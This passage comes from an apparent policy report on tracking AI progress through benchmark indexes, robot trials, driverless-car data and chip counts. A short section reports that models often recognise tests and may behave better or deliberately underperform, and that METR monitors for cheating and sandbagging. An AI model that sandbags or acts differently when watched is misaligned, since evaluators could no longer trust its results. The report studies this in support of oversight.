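Epoch AI's solution is to keep the old benchmarks and combine their scores in a single index, the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which covered 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. If several models have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one, Epoch can use their scores to work out how much harder the second is. It can then place a new model on the scale even if that model has taken only hard benchmarks, provided that at least four of its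 scores fall between 10% and 90%.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the approach, and Epoch AI gives the current equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or its score on the index. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and s is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without release dates or compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

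The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope (0.21, compared with 0.08 for WeirdML). A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would cross the useful range of ARC-AGI in about 11 months and that of WeirdML in two and a half years, which fits Epoch's estimate of how quickly benchmarks saturate. The size of a point is arbitrary, because Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A year of recent progress is about 70% of the difference between those two models.

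On 11 November 2026, Epoch's newsletter reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on Epoch's index, a record and above the trend. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, and at the recent rate a five-point gain takes about four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 a few days later. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an earlier analysis by Lee, listed GPT-6 Astra's score as 166. Epoch recalculates the index as new results arrive, which may explain the difference. Anyone measuring the pace of progress therefore needs to take all the scores from the same edition.

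### What a single scale leaves out

A single index makes sense only if models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, and mostly they do. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models tested on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

The remaining differences between scores can matter a good deal. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led the overall index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A government worried about the automation of AI research might reasonably pay more attention to the software engineering score.

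The choice of index can also affect whether progress seems to be speeding up. Todd compared Claude Mythos Preview's results on two indexes. Outside estimates put the model on trend on Epoch's index, but on Anthropic's version, which probably uses a larger set of internal tests, it seemed to show six months of progress in about two months. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more tasks in which a model acts on its own. However, the outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's figures, and Anthropic had apparently assigned the score of 130 to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the difference may therefore have come from the conversion.

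Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to all such scales, arguing that nobody has a measure of AI capability with equal units, in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. Without one, Lewis thinks, nobody can establish that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". The two measures described here give this some support, since frontier progress looks fairly linear on Epoch's index but exponential when measured in hours.

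The objection is less serious for monitoring than it sounds, because officials mostly want to know whether progress has sped up, and they can compare rates on one scale without knowing its true shape. They still have to check whether the scale itself caused a sudden change, as it could in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found.

### The OECD's ratings

METR's main set of tasks leaves out robots, and a score on Epoch's index does not show how AI compares with people. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tried to fill both gaps with its AI Capability Indicators, introduced in June 2025, which rate AI on nine abilities: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence.

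For each ability, experts described five levels of performance, with the fifth equivalent to human ability. They then judged which level the best existing systems had reached. In the first edition, which reflected the systems of late 2024, every ability was at level 2 or 3. Language was at level 3, while manipulation (handling physical objects) and robotic intelligence were at level 2.

These ratings are easy for a minister to understand, and they put robots and software in the same framework. AI cannot reach the top of the scale until it matches people. But the scale has only five levels, so an ability can improve for years without moving up one. That makes the indicators better suited to describing where AI stands than to measuring its pace. They also depend on expert panels, which take time. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by roughly 30 points since late 2024, more than the gap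 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so the first ratings are a poor guide to current language models.

### Training to the test

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) gives the examples of schools that teach to the test because they depend on exam results, and programmers who write long, repetitive programs because their employers count lines of code.

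AI developers have similar incentives, because high scores attract customers and investors. They can train a model on problems very like those in a benchmark, which raises its score by more than its general ability. Keeping the questions secret reduces this problem but does not remove it. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. Tasks that a computer can check are also convenient for benchmarks, so test designers tend to choose the kinds of work in which AI is improving fastest, even when nobody is trying to inflate the scores.

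Gasser and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they argue that AI is unusually exposed to Goodhart's law because benchmark results feed directly into training and models adapt while evaluators are still testing them. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, and METR keeps some of its tasks private. When METR tests openly published models on those tasks, it uses hosting companies that retain none of the data. Most of the adaptation happens later, when the developer trains the next version. That is still a problem for monitoring, which tracks trends by comparing successive versions.

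### Models that recognise a test

AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them, according to METR's *Progress Report*, and they can and do behave better as a result. This most weakens tests of how a model chooses to act, such as whether it would do something harmful given the chance, because a good result may mean only that the model recognised the test.

Tests of capability are less affected by models noticing that they are being tested. Noticing does not enable a model to solve a problem that is beyond it, so success without cheating is still good evidence. A failure is harder to interpret, because a capable model might hold back. If models did this more often as they improved, progress would look slower than it was, and evaluators could miss an acceleration. METR has improved its automated monitors to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance. It is also considering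 simulations realistic enough that a model would not recognise them as tests, but does not know whether they are feasible.

### The gap between tests and work

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that tests often fail to predict how AI performs in practice. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) summarises two reasons why: models can produce inflated results, and test conditions can differ from those in which people use AI. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite right answer, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and unwritten goals. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

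The November update tried to measure some of this. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised inflated claims about AI, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and told reporters that much more such work was needed.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. People graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of an employee, and no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's own index.

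Among the better results, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But on research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution about using AI to grade open-ended tests. One organisation's tasks cannot establish which model is better in general, but two models that tied on the index differed by 17 points on these tasks. This shows that a buyer, or a regulator interested in one kind of work, cannot rely on the index alone.

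Data from companies suggest a wider gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam estimated these horizons from index scores because METR had not measured them directly. Employees may also give a model vague or impossible requests that no benchmark would include. Even so, the gap is too large to treat a 40-hour horizon as a week of real work that a company can hand over to AI.

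### Oversight through inquiry

Gasser and colleagues conclude that oversight relies too heavily on measurement. Governments and companies use benchmarks to assess capability, red teams (people who try to make a system fail) to look for weaknesses, and formal evaluations to certify that a model is safe before release. Gasser and colleagues think all of these are subject to the same competitive pressures as the developers. They would prefer a system that governs AI "through learning and inquiry".

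Under such a system, a test score would presumably prompt further investigation rather than settle whether a model is safe. Some evaluators already work partly this way. When METR tested Mythos 5 on an open-ended research task, it reported that the model had chosen poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) drew on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic as well as on test results. Hong's study is similar, since its description of how the models failed is at least as useful as its percentages.

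Inquiry is harder to game than fixed tests because a developer cannot train a model for questions that nobody has thought of yet. But it is slow, it depends on the investigators' skill, and its findings are difficult to compare from year to year. A government tracking the pace of progress therefore still needs to repeat some fixed tests, even flawed ones, and can use inquiry to find out what a change in the scores means. Thresholds are also harder to base on inquiry. A developer can check in advance whether its model exceeds a published score, but it can't know what an investigator will conclude, and it can dispute that conclusion more easily.

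## Evidence on robots: competitions, trials and sales

A software benchmark is a set of files, so two laboratories that run it on the same model should get nearly the same score. A robot's score also depends on its gripper, its cameras, the lighting and how slippery the table is. Whittlestone and Clark cite both this variability and the cost of test sites and repairs as reasons why it is hard to compare robots from different laboratories. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, adds that a robot can often do a task in several acceptable ways, which makes consistent scoring difficult.

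Researchers therefore run few trials on physical robots. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) cites a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute between a general-purpose robot model and models trained for single tasks. The general model did at least as well on nearly every task, but the institute ran 47,000 trials in simulation and only 1,800 on real robots. Small samples make measured success rates imprecise. If a robot succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts, its measured success rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%.

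### What demonstrations leave out

The public sees new robots mostly through company videos. Rivière and Denain, who reviewed the evidence task by task for Epoch AI, found that most demonstrations are short and heavily edited. SkildAI's video of a robot putting earphones into their charging case is sped up by varying amounts, so viewers can only guess how long the robot took. In a demonstration from Berkeley, a robot positioned the planks of an IKEA shelf while a person put in all the screws, and the final plank had special handles for the robot to grip.

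A more informative example is an hour of uncut video from the company Figure, in which a humanoid sorts packages on a conveyor belt. Figure claims 95% accuracy. Viewers can see that the robot was about four times slower than an average worker, but not how it would handle new types of package. Rivière and Denain regard this ability to transfer a skill to new objects and places as the main bottleneck, and found that companies rarely demonstrate it.

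Viewers also cannot tell from a video whether a person is steering the robot. Developers have a legitimate reason to operate robots remotely, because they need recordings of people guiding robots to train the models that will later control them. The Chinese maker AgiBot has run about 100 remotely operated humanoids for up to 17 hours a day, according to Stanford HAI. But film of those robots could look much like film of robots acting alone. An official watching a demonstration would need to know who was in control, how many attempts the company had filmed, and whether the robot had practised with the same objects.

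Rivière and Denain use such evidence to rate each task on a scale from early research to commercial use. Picking varied items in a warehouse is at the top, with reliability above 99% according to roboticists they interviewed. Sorting packages on a conveyor belt, which works in the laboratory, is in the middle. Connecting the cables inside a computer case is lower, and assembling IKEA furniture is at the bottom. Because these ratings are for particular tasks, they are easier to check than the OECD's single level for robotic intelligence. If Epoch repeated the exercise every year with the same tasks, a government could see which had moved up.

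### Competitions

A competition removes much of the doubt about whether a robot's performance was staged, because the organiser chooses the task, every team attempts it in the same place, and spectators see the failures. The best-known examples come from DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2004 it offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert. None finished, and the best covered about seven miles. In 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and in 2007 six completed a course through mock city streets with other traffic.

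DARPA's Robotics Challenge set tasks based on disaster response, such as driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Three of the 23 teams in the 2015 final completed all eight tasks, and many robots fell over. People supervised the robots remotely over a deliberately poor connection, so the scores measured how well operators and robots worked together rather than what the robots could do alone.

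The desert races showed very rapid progress, with vehicles going from covering seven miles to finishing the full course in about a year and a half. But Stanford HAI dates the mass deployment of driverless cars to 2025, twenty years after the first vehicles finished, and many predictions that it would come sooner were wrong. A team can win a prize by succeeding once, so a competition provides little evidence about whether cars can succeed millions of times with the public on board, as a taxi company needs them to.

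Amazon's yearly contest, held from 2015 to 2017, was closer to an actual job. Teams' robots had to pick items from shelves and stow them, which is much of the work in the company's warehouses. The contests showed how well the robots and algorithms of the time could adapt to an industrial problem. Amazon then stopped holding them, and Whittlestone and Clark's understanding is that progress had been slower than the company hoped.

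Amazon now has a robot that does this work. Its Vulcan arm picks items as different as books and bags of sweets from storage pods and stows them in compartments at close to human speed, and it alerts a person when it can't handle an item. Vulcan still needs an area without people and can barely move from its spot. The contests produced only three results, all from the disappointing years before Vulcan. If they had continued with the same rules, they might have shown when robots became good enough.

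### Shared benchmarks

Researchers can repeat a robot test cheaply in simulation, and scores on simple simulated tasks are already high. RLBench tests whether a simulated robot arm can do 18 short jobs, such as stacking objects, after 100 demonstrations of each. The best success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% by January 2026, according to Stanford HAI.

BEHAVIOR-1K is much harder. Its designers asked people which household jobs they wanted robots to do, and built 1,000 of them in simulated homes. A robot has to move around, handle objects and complete many steps in order. In the benchmark's 2025 competition, the best team completed 12.4% of the tasks. It scored about 26% on a measure that gives partial credit for completed steps, so its robot often made some progress before failing.

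This result has already caused confusion. The body of the AI Index describes BEHAVIOR-1K as a simulation, but its highlights report that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks". Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) repeats the claim and gives folding clothes and washing dishes as examples. The 12% came from simulated robots, but an official who read only the summary would think somebody had tested robots in people's homes.

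The figure also predates general-purpose models that can control robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks covering robot arms, hands, humanoids and navigation. The procedure was as follows:

1. Where a benchmark came with training demonstrations, the model studied them and wrote itself notes, reference movements and small programs. The researchers then froze this material and did not retrain the model.
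2. In each attempt the model looked at the current scene, chose one or more actions, saw the result and decided what to do next.
3. The researchers recorded success within the benchmark's normal limit on the number of steps and, for most benchmarks, within ten times that limit.

GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum on several tests, and even with the normal limit it matched or beat the best published result on most of them. Its success rates were lowest on BEHAVIOR and on a multi-stage navigation test.

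The scores depended heavily on the test conditions. On a humanoid benchmark called SIMPLE, studying the demonstrations raised success on four tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%. On RoboDojo, which requires precise work with robot arms, the longer limit roughly tripled success to 81.9%, which implies about 27% under the normal limit. The 27% figure is fairer for comparison with older systems, while the 81.9% figure shows that the model can often notice a mistake and try again. If a government compared 27% from one year with 82% from the next, the entire increase would be due to the change in rules.

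The same researchers then used the model to control eight real robot set-ups, including single and paired arms, a wheeled robot and a humanoid. It did well at grasping objects on a table, and sometimes moved a camera to get a better view. Soft materials, precise contact and long tasks remained difficult. Extra steps helped much less than in simulation, because a physical robot can break something, wear out or run out of time while it keeps trying. Demonstrations were expensive to collect or did not exist. Even simple tasks cost more and took longer than a commercial user would accept.

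Real robots from the company Physical Intelligence also scored much lower than the best results in simulation. They succeeded about 52% of the time on the Robot Olympics, a set of challenge tasks that includes unlocking a door with a key, according to Rivière and Denain. The company had collected up to nine hours of training data for most of the tasks. The robot with the key was about five times slower than a person, and the company did not show it opening any other lock. The 52% therefore reflects performance on tasks the robots had practised, and the rate would probably be lower in an unfamiliar house.

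Researchers are now producing these evaluations quickly. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), which compares general AI models on a benchmark called RoboColiseum, cites six other evaluations of GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller. These separate evaluations do not yet form a series, which would require somebody to run the same test on each new model, keeping the tasks, demonstrations and step limit the same. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* proposes a stricter design, with no demonstrations of the test tasks and a simulated world that keeps changing while the model thinks. In a prototype of this design, the model sometimes forgot the effects of its own actions, such as leaving a refrigerator open.

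### Driverless cars

Driverless cars produce the best operating data of any advanced robot, because they work in public and regulators require reports on them. By late 2025 Waymo had about 2,500 cars making around 450,000 trips a week, according to Stanford HAI. That is roughly 26 trips per car per day. Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese company Baidu, completed 11 million fully driverless rides in 2025, up 175% from 2024.

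According to the AI Index, Waymo's paid trips in California rose from almost none in mid-2023 to about 284,000 a week. The state reported 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. If both counts use the same definition, the service grew by about 25% between them. A regulator could make this comparison every quarter, but nobody can yet do so for household robots.

Trip counts measure how much automated vehicles are used, but measuring their safety requires data on crashes and miles driven. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. California's utilities regulator requires robotaxi companies to report trips and miles. For years California also published how often safety drivers had to take over from cars being tested, but a company could improve its figure by choosing easier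 roads.

Waymo's researchers compared its crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Over 56.7 million miles to January 2025, they found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. The company had an interest in the result, and the human figures are partly estimated because drivers do not report every minor crash to the police.

That distance is too short to support a firm conclusion about deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles. The chance of seeing no deaths in m miles is e^(−rm), where r is the death rate per mile. That chance falls to 5% when rm is about 3, which at the human rate means 250 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death before anyone could say with 95% confidence that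 its death rate was lower than the average driver's. Each change to the software also makes it uncertain whether the old miles still count.

The data have geographical gaps too. Stanford HAI found no comparable public figures for European operators, and Apollo Go is one of the few Chinese services that publishes detailed numbers. Most of the cars drive in places with good weather, and remote staff can take over when necessary. It would be useful for regulators' forms to also ask how many cars each of these staff oversees, because a fall in human help would be progress that ride counts do not show.

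### Installations and robots per worker

The longest-running figures on factory robots come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 and more than 600,000 in 2025, a rise of 11%. The change varied sharply by region, according to the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots, 20% more than the year before. Installations rose by 12% in the United States but fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) reports that they fell by 11% across the European Union.

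China installed 295,000 robots in 2024. Subtracting its figures from the world totals leaves about 247,000 robots for all other countries in 2024 and almost exactly the same number in 2025, so almost all the growth was in China. A German minister who saw only the global growth figure of 11% would get the wrong impression of the pace in Germany.

Installations are also a poor measure of progress in AI. Rivière and Denain point out that most industrial robots follow fixed routines, such as welding the same joint on thousands of cars. Installations rise when a carmaker builds a plant, whether or not robots have become more capable. In Brazil, for example, the car industry's installations rose by 212% in 2025, most likely because of Chinese investment in factories. The federation counts service robots separately. Sales of those for professional use grew faster than industrial robot installations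 overall, rising by 24% to almost 250,000 in 2025. Nearly half were for transport and logistics.

To compare countries of different sizes, the federation publishes robot density, the number of working industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. It takes these figures from successive editions of its annual data:

| Year of data | World | South Korea | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 162 | 1,012 | 429 |
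| 2024 | 132 | 1,220 | 449 |
| 2025 | 152 | 1,066 | 469 |

The table's figures for world robot density are not all comparable, and the apparent fall of almost a fifth in 2024 and recovery of two-thirds of the loss a year later did not happen. In the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), China had 470 robots per 10,000 employees and ranked third in the world. In the next edition, described in the federation's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, it had 166 and ranked 22nd. China's statistics office had updated its labour data, so the federation divided the number of robots by a much larger number of workers. On the new basis, China's density grew by 17% that year.

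The changes in the latest edition are harder to explain. In the federation's figures, world robot density rose by 15% in 2025, but the number of robots rose by only 9%. Both can be right only if manufacturing employment fell by about 5% in a year. South Korea's density fell by an eighth even though its factories installed 30,000 robots. Further revisions to the data seem a more likely explanation than mass scrapping of robots or mass dismissals of workers.

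Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International welcomed the correction for China but said people would have to rethink how they see the country as a robot power (Demaitre, 2026, *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*). Any government that had based its industrial policy on China's third place had relied on a ranking that a new count of workers could change. The number of robots, which the revision did not affect, would have been a safer basis. Density is still useful within one edition, or for a country whose employment data are stable.

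### Counting humanoids

The best count of humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 is about 20,000, and the research firms Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint Research roughly agree on it. The much higher Chinese totals may include robots that other counts leave out. Even after rapid growth, humanoid shipments are only about 7% of the number of industrial robots that factories install in half a year.

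Shipment counts are also a poor measure here because the machines differ so much. Unitree sells its R1 humanoid from $4,900, while Stanford University puts average selling prices as high as $200,000 in 2024. Forty R1s at the starting price cost about as much as one $200,000 robot, but add forty times as much to a shipment count. If makers reported sales by price band and type of buyer, officials could distinguish robots bought for factories from those bought for shows.

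Hours of work would be an even better measure of progress. Figure's humanoid spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. That is about 26 hours a week and 72 parts an hour, rates a factory manager can compare with those of a person or an ordinary robot arm. Stanford HAI notes that most humanoid companies still announce plans and intended uses rather than verified operating data.

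### Which figures a government could use now

The four kinds of evidence suggest very different rates of progress. Benchmark scores have risen fastest, partly because researchers have given models more help and more attempts. Driverless taxis have expanded quickly in the cities that allow them. Humanoid shipments have almost quadrupled in a year from a small base, while the number of factory robots in use grows by about 10% a year. These results are compatible if robots are learning new tasks well before they become cheap and reliable enough to sell.

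Two of the four kinds of evidence are ready for regular use: robot installation figures and driverless-car data. The federation's installation figures cover the world and go back many years. It publishes them about nine months late but releases some results sooner. The International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) gave 38,000 American installations in June, and the September figure was almost 38,500. Governments should use the numbers installed in each country and treat density with caution. Driverless-car data are more frequent and reflect more advanced AI, at least in places such as California where companies have to file them. Other governments could make similar reports a condition of a licence.

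Humanoid shipments could also be tracked regularly once those counting them agree on what to include. Competitions have been too irregular to track progress, and benchmarks change too much between evaluations, so governments lack a regular measure of what robots can do outside a simulation. Whittlestone and Clark suggested that governments pay for one by developing better ways of testing robots and hosting competitions, for example for smart industrial robots. Their reasons included the effect of robots on manufacturing, jobs, disaster response and the military balance.

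Such a test would need the same tasks every year, objects the teams had not seen, enough attempts to limit the role of chance, and a record of any human help. It would be expensive, and the first results might be dull. But Amazon's experience is a good argument for public funding. A company that wants a better warehouse robot has little reason to keep paying for a contest when progress is slow, while a government tracking the pace of progress also learns from slow years.

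## Counts of computing power, money, people and papers

Tests and sales figures describe AI systems that already exist. A government that wants earlier warning can also track what goes into building them. Developers train frontier models in large data centres, which take many months to build. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes these sites as "early, concrete signals" of how quickly the capacity to develop AI is expanding. Epoch AI tracks their construction through satellite images and building permits.

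Chips are also easier to count than capabilities are to measure. A handful of companies design nearly all of them, and most of those companies publish their revenue every quarter. Training a model on test questions can raise its benchmark score, but it does not change these figures. Inputs are therefore natural candidates for leading indicators, provided that more input leads to more capability.

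### Counting the world's AI chips

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100 comes from Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, and was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the conversion compares how many 8-bit calculations each chip can perform per second at its peak. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

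Nvidia does not regularly publish how many chips it sells. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out how to estimate the number from the company's accounts:

1. Start from the revenue that Nvidia reports for AI computing. It came to $111 billion for the nine months to October 2025.
2. Split the revenue between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors. In spring 2025, for example, its new Blackwell chips brought in nearly 70% of the total.
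3. Divide each model's revenue by an estimated average price, with a range to allow for error. For H100s and the similar H200s sold in 2025, the range is $22,000 to $30,000.
4. Convert the number of chips of each model into H100-equivalents.

If Nvidia earned $10 billion from H100s in a quarter, it would have sold between about 333,000 and 455,000 of them.

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, a total about 2% lower. Because a Blackwell chip counts for roughly 2.5 H100s, Epoch's figure for computing power is about 7% lower, which is a small error for a method that relies on press reports of prices.

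The figures for other makers are weaker. Google does not disclose its TPU volumes, so Epoch estimates how much Google pays its supplier Broadcom and divides that by an estimated price per chip. Epoch is least confident in its figures for Amazon. In a January 2026 note in *AI chip production*, it was relatively confident that Amazon had shipped more than 2 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, but Amazon's own figure for chips deployed by early 2026 was 1.4 million. Some of the shipped chips may have been awaiting installation.

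Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide AI chip sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch's 90% intervals for particular chips typically span a factor of two. The count leaves out chips for self-driving cars, so it can't be used to estimate the computing power on board robots.

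### Which developers use the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, so ownership records do not show how much compute they have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers use. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, the only one to have disclosed its capacity over time in electrical power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes the conversion:

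1. OpenAI gave its capacity at the end of 2025 as 1.9 gigawatts.
2. Epoch allows for rounding, for errors, and for a 10% chance that the figure includes cooling and other overheads. The result is 1.95 gigawatts, with a 90% interval from 1.44 to 2.29.
3. Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters.
4. It divides the power by what each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but provides 2.5 times the computing power.

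Epoch's power-based estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Epoch also divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the rental price of chips and got 1.64 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 506,000 based on spending and 384,000 based on power.

Epoch had only spending data from which to estimate Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2024. It estimated that the company was then paying for compute at a rate of $3.58 billion a year, enough to rent about 209,000 H100s for a full year at $1.95 an hour each. The main evidence for 2025 is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch widened its interval because a rival's memo to investors is not ideal evidence.

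The last column below divides each median by the 16 million H100-equivalents that were running if installation takes a quarter.

| Developer, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
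| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The five together used about 38% of the total, or about half if installation takes two quarters. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is well within the margin of error. Google and Meta are hard to rank because both also use many chips for other purposes, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

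### How fast computing power is growing

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is doubling every nine months. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT had set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

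This is the growth rate of quarterly sales. The total stock of chips grows at its own rate and roughly tripled in 2025. An official who compared the stock's growth in one year with the growth of sales in the next could report a slowdown that had not happened.

The choice of unit matters even more. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power in 8-bit calculations grew 2.6-fold. An agent has to repeatedly reread a long record of its work, so its speed also depends on how fast chips can read their memory and exchange data. Counting chips would give a lower growth rate than either measure. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose by about 65% in one quarter of 2026, but the total computing power shipped doubled because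 the newer chips were more powerful.

The 4.6-fold figure is probably the most relevant for a government worried about how much work AI can take over, but it also requires the most assumptions about how people use the chips.

Epoch also uses customs records to estimate where chips end up. Since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the computing power and China about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. Smuggling makes these figures less reliable. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

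### Capital spending

Companies often commit money before the chips arrive, so spending is an even earlier signal. Epoch expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's output. The UN panel's projection of $770 billion for the year covers only the largest cloud companies, whose spending has grown by about 70% a year since 2023.

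A company's capital spending also covers things other than AI chips, including land, buildings, power equipment, ordinary servers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Adding what AI companies pay to rent computing power to the cloud companies' capital spending would count some chips twice. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and much of that went to cloud companies that had already reported the cost of buying the chips.

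Spending and computing power also grow at different rates. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a 70% rise in spending should buy about 2.2 times as much new computing power. Epoch found that new capacity grew 2.7-fold in 2025, perhaps because companies devoted more of their budgets to AI. Prices can also rise. Hourly chip rental cost about 30% more by May 2026 than at the start of the year.

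Spending figures are most useful for spotting limits in advance. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding at the same pace.

Epoch identified a second limit by comparing growth rates. OpenAI's computing power has quadrupled each year, while the world's has roughly tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's computing power and kept growing at the faster rate, they would have 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in about five. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch thinks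 that would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. The calculation is deliberately crude, but it gives governments a reason to track the developers' share of the world's chips as well as the total.

### Training compute

Laws tend to use a narrower measure, the number of calculations a developer performs to train one model. For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

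training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

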